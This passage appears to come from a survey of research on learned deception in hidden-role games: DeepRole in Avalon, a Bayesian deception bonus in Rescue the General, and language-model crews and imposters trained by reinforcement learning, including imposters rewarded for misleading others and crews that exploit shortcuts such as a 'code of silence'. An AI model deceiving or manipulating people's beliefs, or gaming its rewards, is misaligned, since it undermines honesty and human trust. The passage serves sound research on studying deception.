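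An earlier system for Werewolf gave its players a human-designed language, with fixed sentence types for stating beliefs, reporting actions and agreeing or disagreeing. Training raised its villagers' win rate from 38.6% to 52.9% in a 16-player game, but the rules differ too much from those of RLupus for a fair comparison. People can read a designed language, but it gives networks less freedom to suit their communication to the game than a language they invent themselves.

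The werewolves in RLupus never learn, so the experiment can't show learned lying. It also can't show whether the villagers' code would work against an opponent trying to break it, since a learning werewolf could copy their signal. The 98% win rate measures how well networks can coordinate when nobody is trying to imitate them.

### Searching ahead in Avalon

The strongest early system, DeepRole, combined learning with a search through possible futures. Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (2019). They built it to play five-player Avalon, in which three crew members, including Merlin, face two imposters, including the Assassin.

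Avalon has up to five missions. For each one, a player proposes a team of two or three, and everyone votes publicly on it. If a majority rejects the team, the next player proposes one, and five rejections in a row lose the game for the crew. Members of an approved team secretly choose success or failure. Crew members must choose success, but one imposter can make the mission fail. The group learns how many players chose failure, but not who they were. The crew wins after three successful missions unless the Assassin then identifies Merlin, and the imposters win after three failed ones.

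DeepRole chooses its moves with *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), a method already successful in poker. The algorithm works through the next part of the game many times. At each decision, it calculates how much better each action would have done than the current strategy $\sigma^t$, and adds up the differences. After $T$ passes, the regret for action $a$ in situation $I$ is

$$R^T(I,a)=\max\Big\{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[v(\sigma^t_{I\to a},I)-v(\sigma^t,I)\big],\,0\Big\},$$

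where $v$ is the expected result, weighted by how likely the other players are to let the game reach $I$, and $\sigma^t_{I\to a}$ is the same strategy except that the player always picks $a$ in that situation. On the next pass, the player chooses actions in proportion to their regrets. If an imposter's regret is 3 for sabotaging a mission and 1 for letting it succeed, it sabotages three times out of four.

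This calculation can lead imposters to bluff without being told to. Suppose the imposters sabotage every mission they join. The crew adapts by refusing teams that include anyone from a failed mission, which makes early sabotage less valuable. The imposters' regret for not letting a mission succeed grows, and they begin to let some succeed so that they will be chosen for later ones.

To judge a position, DeepRole keeps a belief about all the roles at once. There are 10 possible pairs of imposters, 3 choices of Merlin and 2 of the Assassin, which makes 60 assignments. After the public events $h$, the probability of an assignment $\rho$ is

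$$b(\rho\mid h)\;\propto\; b(\rho)\,\cdot\,\mathbb{1}[\rho\text{ is possible given }h]\,\cdot\prod_{i=1}^{5}\pi_i(h\mid\rho).$$

The product multiplies the probabilities that each player would have acted as it did if $\rho$ were true. The middle term is 0 for assignments that logic rules out and 1 for the rest. If players 1 and 2 go on a mission and it fails with one vote for failure, at least one of them is an imposter. The three imposter pairs drawn from players 3, 4 and 5 are then impossible, which leaves 42 of the 60 assignments. If there had been two votes for failure, only 6 would remain.

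The middle term is necessary because the algorithm calculates each player's likelihood separately. If players 1 and 2 are both crew, each must have chosen success, and neither has done anything unlikely. The algorithm has to consider them together to rule out a failed mission.

Five-player Avalon is too large to search to the end, so DeepRole stops at the next proposal and uses a neural network to estimate the result. It has 45 networks, one for each combination of missions won, missions lost and proposals made. Each network receives the name of the proposer and the 60 probabilities, and estimates the crew's chance of winning under each assignment. From these estimates, DeepRole calculates the position's value to a player with any given private information.

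Serrino and colleagues trained the networks backwards from the end of the game. For each network, they generated 120,000 random positions and solved each with 1,500 passes of CFR. The networks for late positions then supplied the estimates needed to solve earlier ones. Training took about 48 hours on 480 processor cores. The method is self-play because one algorithm plans for every seat, but unlike the agents in Hidden Agenda, the networks never learn from complete games.

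CFR is guaranteed to approach a Nash equilibrium when two players have opposite interests, but not when there are five players. Serrino and colleagues therefore tested DeepRole in simulated games against several other programs, including one that used only logical deduction and two that used a different form of search. Whenever at least two of the other four players used DeepRole, the fifth did better with DeepRole than with any of the alternatives. They also tested versions of DeepRole with parts removed, and the weakest was the one that lacked both the deduction step and the layer that estimates win probabilities.

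### A silent player among people

Serrino and colleagues then put DeepRole on a website where people play Avalon, and collected 2,189 games that mixed humans and bots. The humans knew which players were bots and could chat freely. DeepRole sent no messages and ignored theirs. The table shows how often the fifth player's team won.

| Fifth player | Other four | All games | As crew | As imposter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
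| DeepRole | DeepRole | 46.9% | 34.4% | 65.6% |
| Human | DeepRole | 38.8% | 25.6% | 57.8% |
| DeepRole | Humans | 60.0% | 51.4% | 67.4% |
| Human | Humans | 48.1% | 40.3% | 59.7% |

In every comparison, the team did better with DeepRole in the fifth seat than with a human. The results with four DeepRole players come from well over a thousand human games, and those differences are much too large to be chance. But this setting favors the bots, because the human's teammates can't understand anything the human says.

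Games with four humans are a better test, but Serrino and colleagues had only 80 with DeepRole in the fifth seat. The overall difference of 12 percentage points is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The 8-point difference for imposters alone is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. DeepRole was probably a better player than the average regular on that website, but these games are not good evidence that it was better at passing for crew.

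The DeepRole paper was published at NeurIPS 2019, and an anonymous reviewer for the conference knew of no earlier method that beat people at a game with several players and hidden moves. The reviewer also noted that most of DeepRole's components extend those of DeepStack, a poker program.

A player can ignore all conversation and still win, because votes and missions carry a good deal of evidence and a player who doesn't listen can't be swayed by what others say. DeepRole had never trained on human play, but when it played as crew with four humans, its belief in the correct pair of imposters rose quickly in the games where the crew completed its missions. When three missions failed, it was often because DeepRole's belief had settled on the wrong players.

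The crew still seems to win much less often when it can't talk. When all five players are DeepRole, the crew wins 34.4% of games, about half the 66.7% that Carminati and colleagues calculated for an ideal crew with private messages. A silent Merlin can pass on its knowledge only through proposals and votes, which the Assassin also sees. Some of the gap may come from weaknesses in DeepRole's strategy, and the two causes are hard to separate without knowing how well an ideal silent crew would do.

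Later work has kept DeepRole's division of labour and added speech. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025), a separate model works out the probabilities from votes and missions. A language model speaks and can nudge each probability according to what people say. Playing only as crew, and without Merlin, the system won 67% of its games with novice human players.

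The separate model is there because language models of the time could fail at simple deductions. Suppose two of five players are imposters. A mission with Alice and Bob fails, and so does one with Carol and Dave. Each pair must contain exactly one imposter, so Eve, the fifth player, is innocent. Two smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 didn't work this out. A table of possible role assignments like DeepRole's gives the answer at once.

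### Blending in without words

The clearest case in these studies of a player hiding what it knows comes from a crew member. In one filmed game, a human played as ordinary crew alongside DeepRole players. After three missions, he had worked out who the imposters were, but a teammate kept voting against teams the human knew were safe. The crew won, and the teammate turned out to be Merlin, who had known who the imposters were from the start. Serrino and colleagues interpret the votes as an attempt to look ignorant. In another game, a human Merlin repeatedly proposed teams without imposters, and DeepRole's Assassin identified him as Merlin.

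Merlin can hide its role by sometimes voting against a safe team. Suppose that ordinary crew members approve a safe team half the time, while Merlin always does. Each approval then doubles the odds that the voter is Merlin, and a single refusal shows that the voter is not Merlin. If Merlin also refuses half the time, its votes no longer help others identify it, but it delays some good missions. Imposters should, in theory, also hide by imitating ordinary crew members.

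Merlin's refusals of safe teams meet the definition of deception if the search favours them because they mislead the Assassin. This would be easy to check in DeepRole, because its beliefs and strategies can be read as numbers. Researchers could remove the Assassin's guess from the rules and see whether Merlin stops refusing these teams. Serrino and colleagues offer only the filmed games as evidence, so it is not known how often Merlin does this or how much it gains.

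The imposters in Hidden Agenda are weaker evidence of deception than DeepRole, but better evidence that a strategy can emerge without being built in. DeepRole starts with the rules, a procedure for logical deduction and a search that considers every player's replies. Agents in Hidden Agenda have only pictures, votes and rewards, yet some imposters learned to avoid witnesses. There is no measurement of how much this misled the crew. The role predictions could be used to make one, by comparing the crew's error after attacks on isolated victims with its error after attacks with other players nearby.

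Without words, an imposter can hide what it does and vote against innocent players, but it can't give a false alibi or a vague answer. Such a vote is the closest it can come to a false statement, but it is also how an imposter normally gets rid of an opponent. *Hidden Agenda* and DeepRole therefore can't show whether networks would learn to say false things, or whether other players would believe them.

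Speech probably matters more to imposters than to the crew. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) tested players who do talk, using a trained policy to control either their statements or their votes and night-time actions. Villagers benefited more from trained votes and night-time actions, and werewolves from trained statements. The paper's explanation is that villagers can be honest and concentrate on finding werewolves, whereas werewolves have to invent a convincing story.

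None of the three wordless systems rewarded a player for changing another player's beliefs, but imposters in the game Rescue the General did receive such a reward.

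## What changes when imposters are rewarded for misleading others?

*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) introduced both the game Rescue the General and the reward for misleading others. In the game, blue players must rescue a general, a single red player must find and kill the general first, and green players are neutral. Each player sees only the nearby part of the map, and the blue players must cooperate without knowing which of the others is red.

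*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) later used a version with one red player, one green and four blue on a 32-by-32 grid. Players can move, shoot and interact with things beside them, including the general. They can't send messages, so red can mislead the others only by where it goes and what it does. Other researchers have since rewarded language-model imposters for lowering the crew's beliefs through speech.

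The survey *AI Deception* uses "deceptive reinforcement learning" to mean training in which the designer builds deception into the agent's objective. But Aitchison and colleagues also trained players without the extra reward, and those runs test whether red learns to deceive from the game's own rewards alone.

### The deception bonus

The bonus depends on how much an action changes an observer's belief about the player who took it. Let $b_z$ be the probability that the observer gives to the player having role $z$, and let $z^*$ be the player's true role. If players in role $z$ take action $a$ with probability $\pi_z(a)$, Bayes' rule gives the observer's new belief in the truth:

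$$b'_{z^*}=\rho\, b_{z^*},\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_{z^*}(a)}{\sum_z \pi_z(a)\,b_z}.$$

$\rho$ is the factor by which the action multiplies the observer's belief in the player's true role. The action has misled the observer if $\rho$ is below 1 and helped reveal the role if $\rho$ is above 1. The player's bonus is $-\log\rho$. Aitchison and colleagues call this method Bayesian belief manipulation.

Suppose there are only two roles, and the observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain player is the imposter, which is true. The player does something that imposters do 10% of the time and crew members 50% of the time. Then

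$$\rho=\frac{0.1}{0.2\cdot 0.1+0.8\cdot 0.5}\approx 0.24.$$

The observer's belief that the player is an imposter falls from 0.2 to about 0.05, and the player earns a bonus of about 1.4. If the player instead does something that imposters do 50% of the time and crew members 1% of the time, $\rho$ is about 4.6, the belief rises to 0.93, and the player loses about 1.5.

Over a whole game, these bonuses add up to the logarithm of the starting belief divided by the final one. An imposter therefore earns the same total, about 1.4, for lowering an observer's belief from 20% to 5% in one step or in ten. The formula rewards changes in belief whether or not they affect the game, so lowering the belief from 5% to 0.5% earns even more, about 2.3, although few crew members would treat a 5% suspect differently from a 0.5% suspect.

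An imposter can't keep earning the bonus from observers who know how imposters behave. Suppose there are two actions, and crew members choose each half the time. An imposter that chooses the innocent-looking one 10% of the time gains 1.4 when it does and loses 0.44 when it doesn't, an average of about −0.25. If it always chose the innocent-looking action, observers who had learned this would raise their belief that it is an imposter from 20% to 33%, and it would lose 0.5 each time. Its best choice is to copy the crew's even split, which makes $\rho$ equal to 1 and the bonus zero.

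The reward thus leads imposters to imitate the crew, which is also the best strategy in theory. *AI Deception* describes a similar strategy in which agents choose actions that fit several possible goals, so that observers can't tell which one is real. An imposter can earn an average reward above zero only if observers misunderstand how imposters behave, perhaps because it has changed its behaviour faster than they have learned.

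*Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) was a forerunner of this kind of reward. It uses information theory to train agents either to share their goals through their behaviour or to hide them. Aitchison and colleagues name it as the work most similar to theirs.

### Estimating what others think

Red can't see what the blue players believe, so its network estimates each observer's belief and updates the estimate after every action. The update depends on how likely the observer thinks a player in each role would have been to take that action.

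The observer's viewpoint matters because players act on what they can see. If red turns away from the general because a blue player is approaching from the other side, an observer who knows that red can see the blue player may find the turn suspicious, while one who doesn't may think that red never noticed the general. Red's network estimates what the observer thinks red can see. It then calculates how likely a red, green or blue player would be to act as red did in that situation, and applies Bayes' rule.

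Learning to make this estimate requires information players don't have during the game. In the version Sane and colleagues used, training compares the network's guess with what the observer saw.

Red's bonus depends on this estimate of blue's beliefs, so if the estimate is wrong, red can collect the bonus without misleading anyone. Testing whether the method works therefore requires measuring blue's beliefs separately, which Aitchison and colleagues did.

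### What happened in four runs

The researchers trained the players four times with the bonus and four times without it, and measured the average probability that blue players gave to the true roles.

| | Probability blue gave to the true roles |
|---|---|
| Red had the bonus | 0.617 ± 0.08 |
| Red did not have the bonus | 0.707 ± 0.07 |
| Blue only counts the players | 0.659 |

The last figure is what a blue player would score by ignoring everyone's behaviour. It knows its own role for certain, and it knows that one of the other five players is red. It should therefore give the real red player a 20% chance of being red and each of the other four an 80% chance of not being red. The geometric mean over all six players is

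$$(1\cdot 0.8^4\cdot 0.2)^{1/6}\approx 0.659.$$

Under the same formula, blue would score 0.707 if it gave the real red player a 28% chance of being red and divided the rest evenly among the others, and 0.617 if it gave the real red player a chance of about 14%. On these averages, red gave itself away slightly without the bonus, but with the bonus it left blue worse informed than if blue had watched nothing.

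Anyone who understood red's behaviour and updated correctly would, on average, do at least as well as counting. If 0.617 is accurate, blue must have learned something false about how red behaves, which is stronger evidence of deception than ignorance would be. But the two uncertainty ranges overlap, and both include 0.659. The bonus probably made blue's beliefs less accurate, but with only four runs per condition, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

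The bonus did little for red's results. Its score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, so it was still doing badly.

Without the bonus, the neutral green player learned to deceive, but red did not. This is surprising, since red seems to have more to hide. Green may have gained something by making blue unsure of its role. Or it may have behaved in a way that happened to look like another role, and blue's mistake was a side effect. Retraining green among blue players whose actions don't depend on what they believe about it could test this. If green still behaved the same way, misleading blue would not be the reason training favoured that behaviour.

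### Too little to gain, or too hard to discover

Red did not learn deception by itself. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception either was worth little in this game or was worthwhile but hard to discover.

Results from the game support the first explanation. Rescue the General has an optional voting system, but the players never learned to use it well. Without effective votes, a false belief can't get an innocent player ejected, so it matters only if it changes whom blue shoots, follows or avoids. Blue might do best by rescuing the general quickly, regardless of who is red. In the later experiments by Sane and colleagues, blue ended up winning under every training method.

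The small rise in red's score points the same way, but it is harder to interpret because the bonus also changes what red is trying to achieve. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that an extra reward leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged if it has the form

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each situation, $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after a step, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The deception bonus comes close to this form if $\Phi$ is $-\log b_{z^*}$. But when the game ends, red keeps whatever it has earned. Lowering blue's belief from 20% to 5% is worth 1.4 whether or not blue then rescues the general. Red could therefore learn to hide well and neglect the general. Its low score with the bonus doesn't show how much deception would have been worth to a player that used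 it only when it helped.

There is also evidence that deception can be hard for agents to learn even when it is clearly worthwhile. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) includes a task called physical deception, in which a team knows which of several landmarks is the target. The team scores better when one of its members is close to the target and worse when an adversary is close to it. The adversary doesn't know which landmark is the target, so the team should cover all of them to avoid revealing it.

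Agents trained with the paper's method did this about 94% of the time when there were two landmarks. With an older method and the same rewards, one agent typically went straight to the target and the adversary followed it. These agents never deceived an adversary trained with the newer method. The newer method differed mainly in that its critic received every agent's observations and actions during training, much as the extended critic in *Hidden Agenda* received every player's role.

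So the same reward can produce deception with one training method and not with another. In Rescue the General, red's task may be even harder because it has to behave inconspicuously for many steps before this can help it win. If it loses nearly every game anyway, it gets little indication of which actions helped.

Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a version of the same task but rewarded agents for correctly predicting what the others believed, rather than for making those beliefs false. When only the team received this reward, its score rose from 2.21 to 2.76 and the adversary's fell from −15.2 to −17.8. When only the adversary received it, the adversary's score rose to −14.0 and the team's fell to 1.64. These are averages over five runs with the best settings found, so they may somewhat overstate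 the benefit. The results suggest that learning to track beliefs can itself be an obstacle, both for players who want to mislead and for those who want to avoid being misled.

Both explanations could be true, since a small advantage is also harder to detect among many noisy games. To separate them, one could train red with the bonus until it deceives blue reliably, then remove the bonus and continue training. If red kept deceiving blue, the behaviour was probably worthwhile but hard to find, whereas if it stopped, there was probably little to gain. One could also make votes matter more and see whether red learned to deceive without the bonus.

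Four runs in one scenario are enough to show that imposters may fail to learn deception from the game's own rewards, but not how common this is. Some imposters in *Hidden Agenda* learned to avoid witnesses without being rewarded for it, and language models trained only on whether they won or lost have since learned some concealment.

### Letting the game decide when to mislead

If the bonus distracts red from winning, a method by Sane and colleagues could help by having red influence beliefs only when this is likely to earn it more of the game's own reward. A critic learns to predict a player's future reward from what the player sees and its estimate of what each observer believes about it. The method then calculates how changing the probabilities of the player's actions would alter those beliefs a few steps later, and adjusts the policy towards beliefs that the critic rates highly. An imposter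 could learn to hide from the crew but reveal itself to a partner.

Looking further ahead makes the estimated beliefs less reliable because errors accumulate. Sane and colleagues prove that if the log-probabilities of actions are off by at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the estimated belief after $k$ steps can differ from the true one by up to $2k\varepsilon$, summed over all roles. With two roles, an error of 0.05 at each of five steps could shift the estimated probability of each role by as much as 25 percentage points.

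They compared their method with the deception bonus and with ordinary training. Their version of Avalon had two imposters, three crew members, no Merlin and no conversation. The table gives the imposters' win rates with standard errors.

| Training method | Rescue the General | Avalon |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 10.1% ± 4.2 | 34.3% ± 3.2 |
| Deception bonus | 4.7% ± 1.1 | 24.3% ± 9.8 |
| New method, one step ahead | 18.5% ± 7.3 | 36.3% ± 11.0 |
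| New method, three steps ahead | 20.5% ± 13.8 | 42.3% ± 8.8 |
| New method, five steps ahead | 6.6% ± 1.6 | 41.3% ± 3.9 |
| New method, one step ahead, with each observer's view estimated separately | not reported | 55.7% ± 4.8 |

Sane and colleagues conclude that the bonus makes imposters so artificially cautious that observers easily notice. This could happen, as it does with the imposter that always chooses the innocent-looking action, but win rates alone can't show it. In Rescue the General, the difference in win rate between training with the bonus and ordinary training is only a little larger than its standard error. In Avalon, the three runs with the bonus won 44%, 15% and 14% of games, and the first did better than every run without it. Neither these results nor the small improvement that Aitchison and colleagues found is strong evidence about whether the bonus helps an imposter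 win.

The new method's lead in Rescue the General could also be chance. Its best result in Avalon is more convincing, because all three runs, at 49%, 53% and 65%, scored higher than all three runs of ordinary training. But the imposters played against crews that had trained alongside them, and the method may not work as well against crews they haven't trained with. The imposters were also far from ideal play. Carminati and colleagues' calculations imply that in standard five-player Avalon without special roles, two perfect imposters would win at least 70% of games against any crew.

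## How can a language-model crew be trained to talk, listen and vote?

In Rescue the General, red had to estimate what the blue players believed about it. A game played in words can be paused to ask each player directly whom it would vote for. Sarkar and colleagues built their training method around this question. Crew members learn to answer it correctly, and a player who has just spoken earns a reward based on how the crew's answers changed. The method uses no records of human games.

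### A game written as text

During training, the five-player game has a 1×3, 2×2 or 2×3 grid of rooms, and each crew member has three, four or five tasks. After each text observation, the game lists the legal moves. Each move has its own *token*, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word, so the network can choose a move the way it chooses the next word. In a meeting, it can write up to 20 tokens per turn, about the length of the longest quick-chat messages in the original game.

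One player's record of a game often reaches tens of thousands of tokens, so Sarkar and colleagues used RWKV, an open language model that carries a fixed-size memory from one token to the next, much as the agents in *Hidden Agenda* do. Processing each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the game has lasted, whereas in most language models the amount grows. The main experiments use a version with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Each model took less than two days to train on a single graphics processor.

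Before the discussion starts and between messages, the game prompts each living crew member to name the imposter and records the probability its network gives to every possible vote. The answers don't affect the game. Sarkar and colleagues treat them as the crew's beliefs, although they are only a stand-in, since a player might plan to vote for somebody it doesn't suspect.

### Rewarding a win, in English

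The simplest way to train these players is with the terminal reward of +1 or −1, plus some reward for finishing tasks. To keep the messages in English, the researchers subtract the usual penalty for departing from the original model. Training then increases

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t\left[\gamma^t r_t-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid\tau_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid\tau_t)}\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, $\pi_0$ is the original model, and $\lambda=0.05$ sets the strength of the penalty. (The paper has a plus sign before the penalty, which would reward drifting, so this is presumably a misprint.)

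If the trained network gives a token a probability of 10% where the original model gave it 1%, the penalty for writing that token is $0.05\log 10\approx 0.12$. Twenty such tokens in one message would bring a penalty of 2.3, which is more than the difference in reward between winning and losing.

When the researchers set the penalty too low, every model trained with reinforcement learning began filling its turns with random tokens instead of English within a few iterations, and stopped improving. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5 to screen messages for similar faults, such as mixed languages and repeated game instructions, which were frequent in their models with 4 and 7 billion parameters.

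The penalty keeps the crew speaking English, but it doesn't teach them to say anything useful or to vote well. Sarkar and colleagues took a network that could already identify the imposter and trained it further using only the game's reward. It soon lost that ability and voted for every player with equal probability.

### Learning to listen

To prevent this, the researchers added a *listening loss*. At every survey, each living crew member receives the penalty

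$$L_{\text{listen}}=-\log \pi(q\mid\tau),$$

where $q$ is a vote for the true imposter. The game knows the answer, so nobody has to label anything.

*Hidden Agenda* applied the same penalty to its role prediction, but a separate part of the network made that prediction. Here the survey answer and the real vote are the same network output, so correcting one also corrects the other.

The penalty applies before the first message and between messages, so the network learns to use both what it saw and what it hears. A crew member who witnessed the killing should be nearly certain who the imposter is at the first survey, while one who was busy with a task has to rely on the discussion. Over many games, the network can learn how often different kinds of accusation are right.

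On their project page, Sarkar and colleagues give a version of the loss with an extra factor, $(1-\pi(q\mid\tau))^{\gamma_f}$, which concentrates training on the cases the network gets wrong. If $\gamma_f$ were 2, a case where the network already gave the correct answer a probability of 90% would count for 1% of its usual weight.

The researchers first tested listening by itself. They trained RWKV models of five sizes on games in which every player moved at random and the original model wrote the messages. The table shows how accurately each model identified the imposter.

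| Parameters | Original model | After listening training |
|---|---|---|
| 169 million | 15% | 60% |
| 430 million | 18% | 61% |
| 1.5 billion | 20% | 62% |
| 3 billion | 14% | 64% |
| 7 billion | 22% | 65% |

At a meeting of four players, a crew member who guessed among the other three would pick the imposter a third of the time, and the original models did worse than that. A small amount of training on the right question improved accuracy far more than a larger model did. The smallest trained model was much more accurate than the largest untrained one, and making the trained model 40 times larger added only five percentage points. The original model's messages were mostly irrelevant, so these networks probably learned more from their own observations than from the messages.

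### Learning to speak

Nobody can correct a message in the same way, because there is no single right thing to say. Speakers and listeners also depend on each other, since a speaker gains nothing by being informative if listeners ignore it, and listeners do best to ignore a speaker that sends noise.

Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied this trap in simpler tasks. In one, a speaker saw a handwritten digit and sent one of 20 symbols to a listener, who saw another digit and had to name the sum. They added one training term that encouraged the speaker to send different symbols in different situations, and another that encouraged the listener to act differently depending on the symbol. Each agent then had a reason to start using the channel before the other did. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for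 Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already reported higher group rewards when agents earned a bonus for influencing one another.

Those terms encourage agents to use a channel, whether or not they use it well. Eccles and colleagues point out that most ways of reacting to a message do more harm than good. Sarkar and colleagues instead tie both listening and speaking to the true answer. The listening loss trains crew members to use messages to make their beliefs more accurate, and speakers receive a *speaking reward* for messages that have this effect.

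The game adds up the probabilities that the living crew members give to the true imposter:

$$B_t=\sum_{k\in C_t}\pi^k(q\mid\tau^k_t),$$

where $C_t$ is the set of living crew members. Whoever has just spoken earns the change since the previous survey, $B_t-B_{t'}$.

Suppose Red is the imposter and three crew members are alive. The probabilities they assign to Red being the imposter are 0.25, 0.40 and 0.30, which add up to 0.95. Yellow says something, and the probabilities rise to 0.45, 0.60 and 0.50, which add up to 1.55. Yellow earns the increase in the total, 0.60. The speaking reward has the same weight as the reward for the game, so this message earns Yellow more than half the reward for a win.

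Imposters receive the same reward with the sign reversed, so if Red speaks next and lowers the total to 1.15, Red earns 0.40. Unlike the deception bonus in Rescue the General, this reward comes from the listeners' own networks, so an imposter earns it only if the listeners' votes become less likely to be right.

The reward also gives speakers much more feedback than the final result does. Yellow learns at once that its message helped, even if the crew later loses. But the reward depends only on the change between one survey and the next. If Yellow asks Red a question and Red gives itself away in reply, most of the change comes after Red's message, so Yellow gets no speaking reward for it and benefits only if the crew wins. This may be one reason the sample discussions contain many accusations and few questions.

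The sum also includes the speaker's own belief, so in principle Yellow could earn some reward for a message that makes only Yellow more suspicious of the imposter.

Persuasion helps only if the speaker knows whom to accuse. Zhang and colleagues later saw this with models they prompted rather than trained. A 4-billion-parameter model playing a Werewolf crew won 21% of games with ordinary instructions, 12% when told to plan how to influence the other players, and 34% when also told to write down its beliefs about the roles. Training a crew to be persuasive without training it to be right could therefore backfire, though other models did not do worse when told only to plan how to influence the other players.

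### Silence and other shortcuts

With these rewards, the crews learned several ways to win that had little to do with discussion. One was the code of silence, in which crew members wrote blank lines and voted out whoever spoke. In other runs, they stayed in the starting room, where they could see any killing or vote out whoever left.

Both codes fail once the imposter learns to copy them, and a crew member who doesn't know the code looks guilty.

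To break these codes, the researchers used a frozen copy of the listening-only model as one crew member. If the frozen player and the imposter both speak, the rest of the crew can no longer use silence to work out which of the two to vote out. The code would still work in games where the imposter happens to kill the frozen player before the first meeting, but it would be unreliable in the rest, and the researchers considered that enough to treat the problem as fixed.

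Another fault was that tokens for moves began to appear in the middle of discussions, because reinforcement learning had made the tokens for useful moves more likely everywhere. In an example on the project page, one player's whole turn is a stray letter followed by "go east".

To counter this, Sarkar and colleagues trained the models to predict the game's next description as well as to act. This *world-modelling loss* is

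$$L_{\text{world}}=-\log\pi(o_{t+1}\mid\tau_t,a_t),$$

where $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation. If Yellow goes north, for instance, the network has to predict the text that describes the next room and who is in it. This gives the network regular practice at writing ordinary text, so that the tokens for moves do not take over. It also helps RWKV to keep useful details in its fixed-size memory. As a side effect, the crew's messages came to resemble the game's own descriptions, which other players already know how to read.

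### What each kind of training adds

The researchers compared the training methods on a 2×2 grid with four tasks per crew member. The imposter and one crew member were frozen listening-only models, and the other crew members used the method being tested. Each method had three training runs.

A crew that voted at random among four survivors would win a quarter of its games. The untrained models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, each won less than 20%, even though a crew can also win by finishing its tasks.

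Reinforcement learning on the game's result made the smaller model much better than the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. Adding the listening loss improved it greatly again, and adding the speaking reward improved it slightly more. The complete method won about twice as often as reinforcement learning alone and more than three times as often as the larger untrained model.

The small gain from the speaking reward is hard to interpret. To keep training stable, the researchers gave the listening loss a weight of 3.0 in the complete method but only 0.1 when they left the speaking reward out. The heavier listening loss could account for some or all of the gain, or it could have hurt performance and hidden part of the speaking reward's benefit. Separating the two effects would require a run with a listening weight of 3.0 and no speaking reward.

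Even without the speaking reward, crew members who had learned to listen often said whom they suspected. Sarkar and colleagues call this emergent because nothing directly rewarded good messages. A likely explanation is that one network produces both votes and words, so training it to put a high probability on Red when voting may also make it more likely to name Red when speaking.

The methods ranked in broadly the same order in games of other sizes. The crew did somewhat better in smaller layouts, where the imposter has trouble killing anyone unseen, and worse with more tasks to finish. It won much more often with more crew members, because it could survive a wrong vote. All training games had four crew members, so this also shows that the models could play in group sizes they had not been trained on.

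### What the crew learned to say

The untrained model invented a wider story around the game or acted out the part of a crew member without saying anything useful. After full training, crew members often accused the imposter directly or at least mentioned its name. Some also described what looked like evidence. For example, if the body was in room (0,1), a crew member might say that Green was leaving that room, which suggests that Green was running away.

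The reward depended on a message's effect and not its wording, so the choice to accuse by name and mention who left the room is emergent in a limited sense. However, accusing a suspect is the most obvious way to change votes, and the original model had presumably been trained on many accusations. The mentions of who left the room may owe even more to training, because the world-modelling loss trained the network to write such lines, and the researchers say it made messages resemble observations. A crew member that writes one may be reporting a memory or producing a likely description of the game.

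Mentioning a player's name generally made the others more likely to vote for that player. On the project page, Sarkar and colleagues give an example in which a crew member says two players are innocent and then votes for one of them. They take this to mean that even a favourable mention raises suspicion. But another player had accused the same person in the first message of that discussion, which could also explain the vote. One could easily test this with the survey by inserting a neutral or favourable sentence with a randomly chosen name and seeing how the next answers change.

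Larger models share at least part of this weakness. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 1,224 accusations and milder expressions of suspicion from Werewolf games to 40 open models or model settings, with up to 120 billion parameters. Each model played a villager. Before seeing a message, it rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (certainly a villager) to +3 (certainly a werewolf). Afterwards it reported, on a scale of the same length, how far its opinion had moved.

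A direct accusation moved the average rating of the accused towards "werewolf" by 0.98 points if the accuser was a villager and by 0.74 points if the accuser was a werewolf. It also made the accuser look more innocent, by 0.51 points for villagers and 0.34 points for werewolves. An imposter can therefore shift suspicion onto a crew member and away from itself by accusing them.

When a model already trusted the accuser, the accuser's real role made almost no difference. The model's view of the accused shifted by 0.94 points if the accuser was a villager and by 0.96 if it was a werewolf. Distrust helped mainly in the larger models. In those with at least 30 billion parameters, an accusation from a distrusted werewolf made the accused look 0.12 points more innocent and the accuser 0.47 points guiltier.

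These models had no special training for the game. Yang and colleagues also showed them their own earlier rating when asking how much it had changed, which may have affected the answer. Even so, the results suggest that the crews' readiness to follow an accusation is not limited to one small model. This readiness helps a crew agree on a suspect quickly, but an imposter can exploit it by making a false accusation.

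### Imposters that accuse back

Sarkar and colleagues tested whether the crew had only learned to beat one frozen imposter. They trained new imposters against the current crew, rewarding them for winning and for lowering the crew's belief that they were imposters. They then trained a new crew against those imposters and repeated the process several times.

The trained imposters accused crew members in return and, as theory predicts, copied the way crew members spoke. These tactics sometimes worked. Crew members who had not seen the killing tended to support whatever someone else had claimed, which sometimes meant supporting the imposter. At a meeting of three crew members and the imposter, winning over just one crew member can produce a two-two tie, and then nobody leaves.

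Training rewarded imposters for misleading the crew, but didn't specify that they should do it by accusing other players or copying their speech. The untrained model did the same to a lesser degree when it played the imposter against strong crews, so training seems to have strengthened an existing habit. Sarkar and colleagues attribute the untrained model's behavior to the tendency of language models to continue in the style of the preceding text. After three players have written "the imposter is Player Green", a similar sentence with a different name is a likely continuation, even without any plan to deceive.

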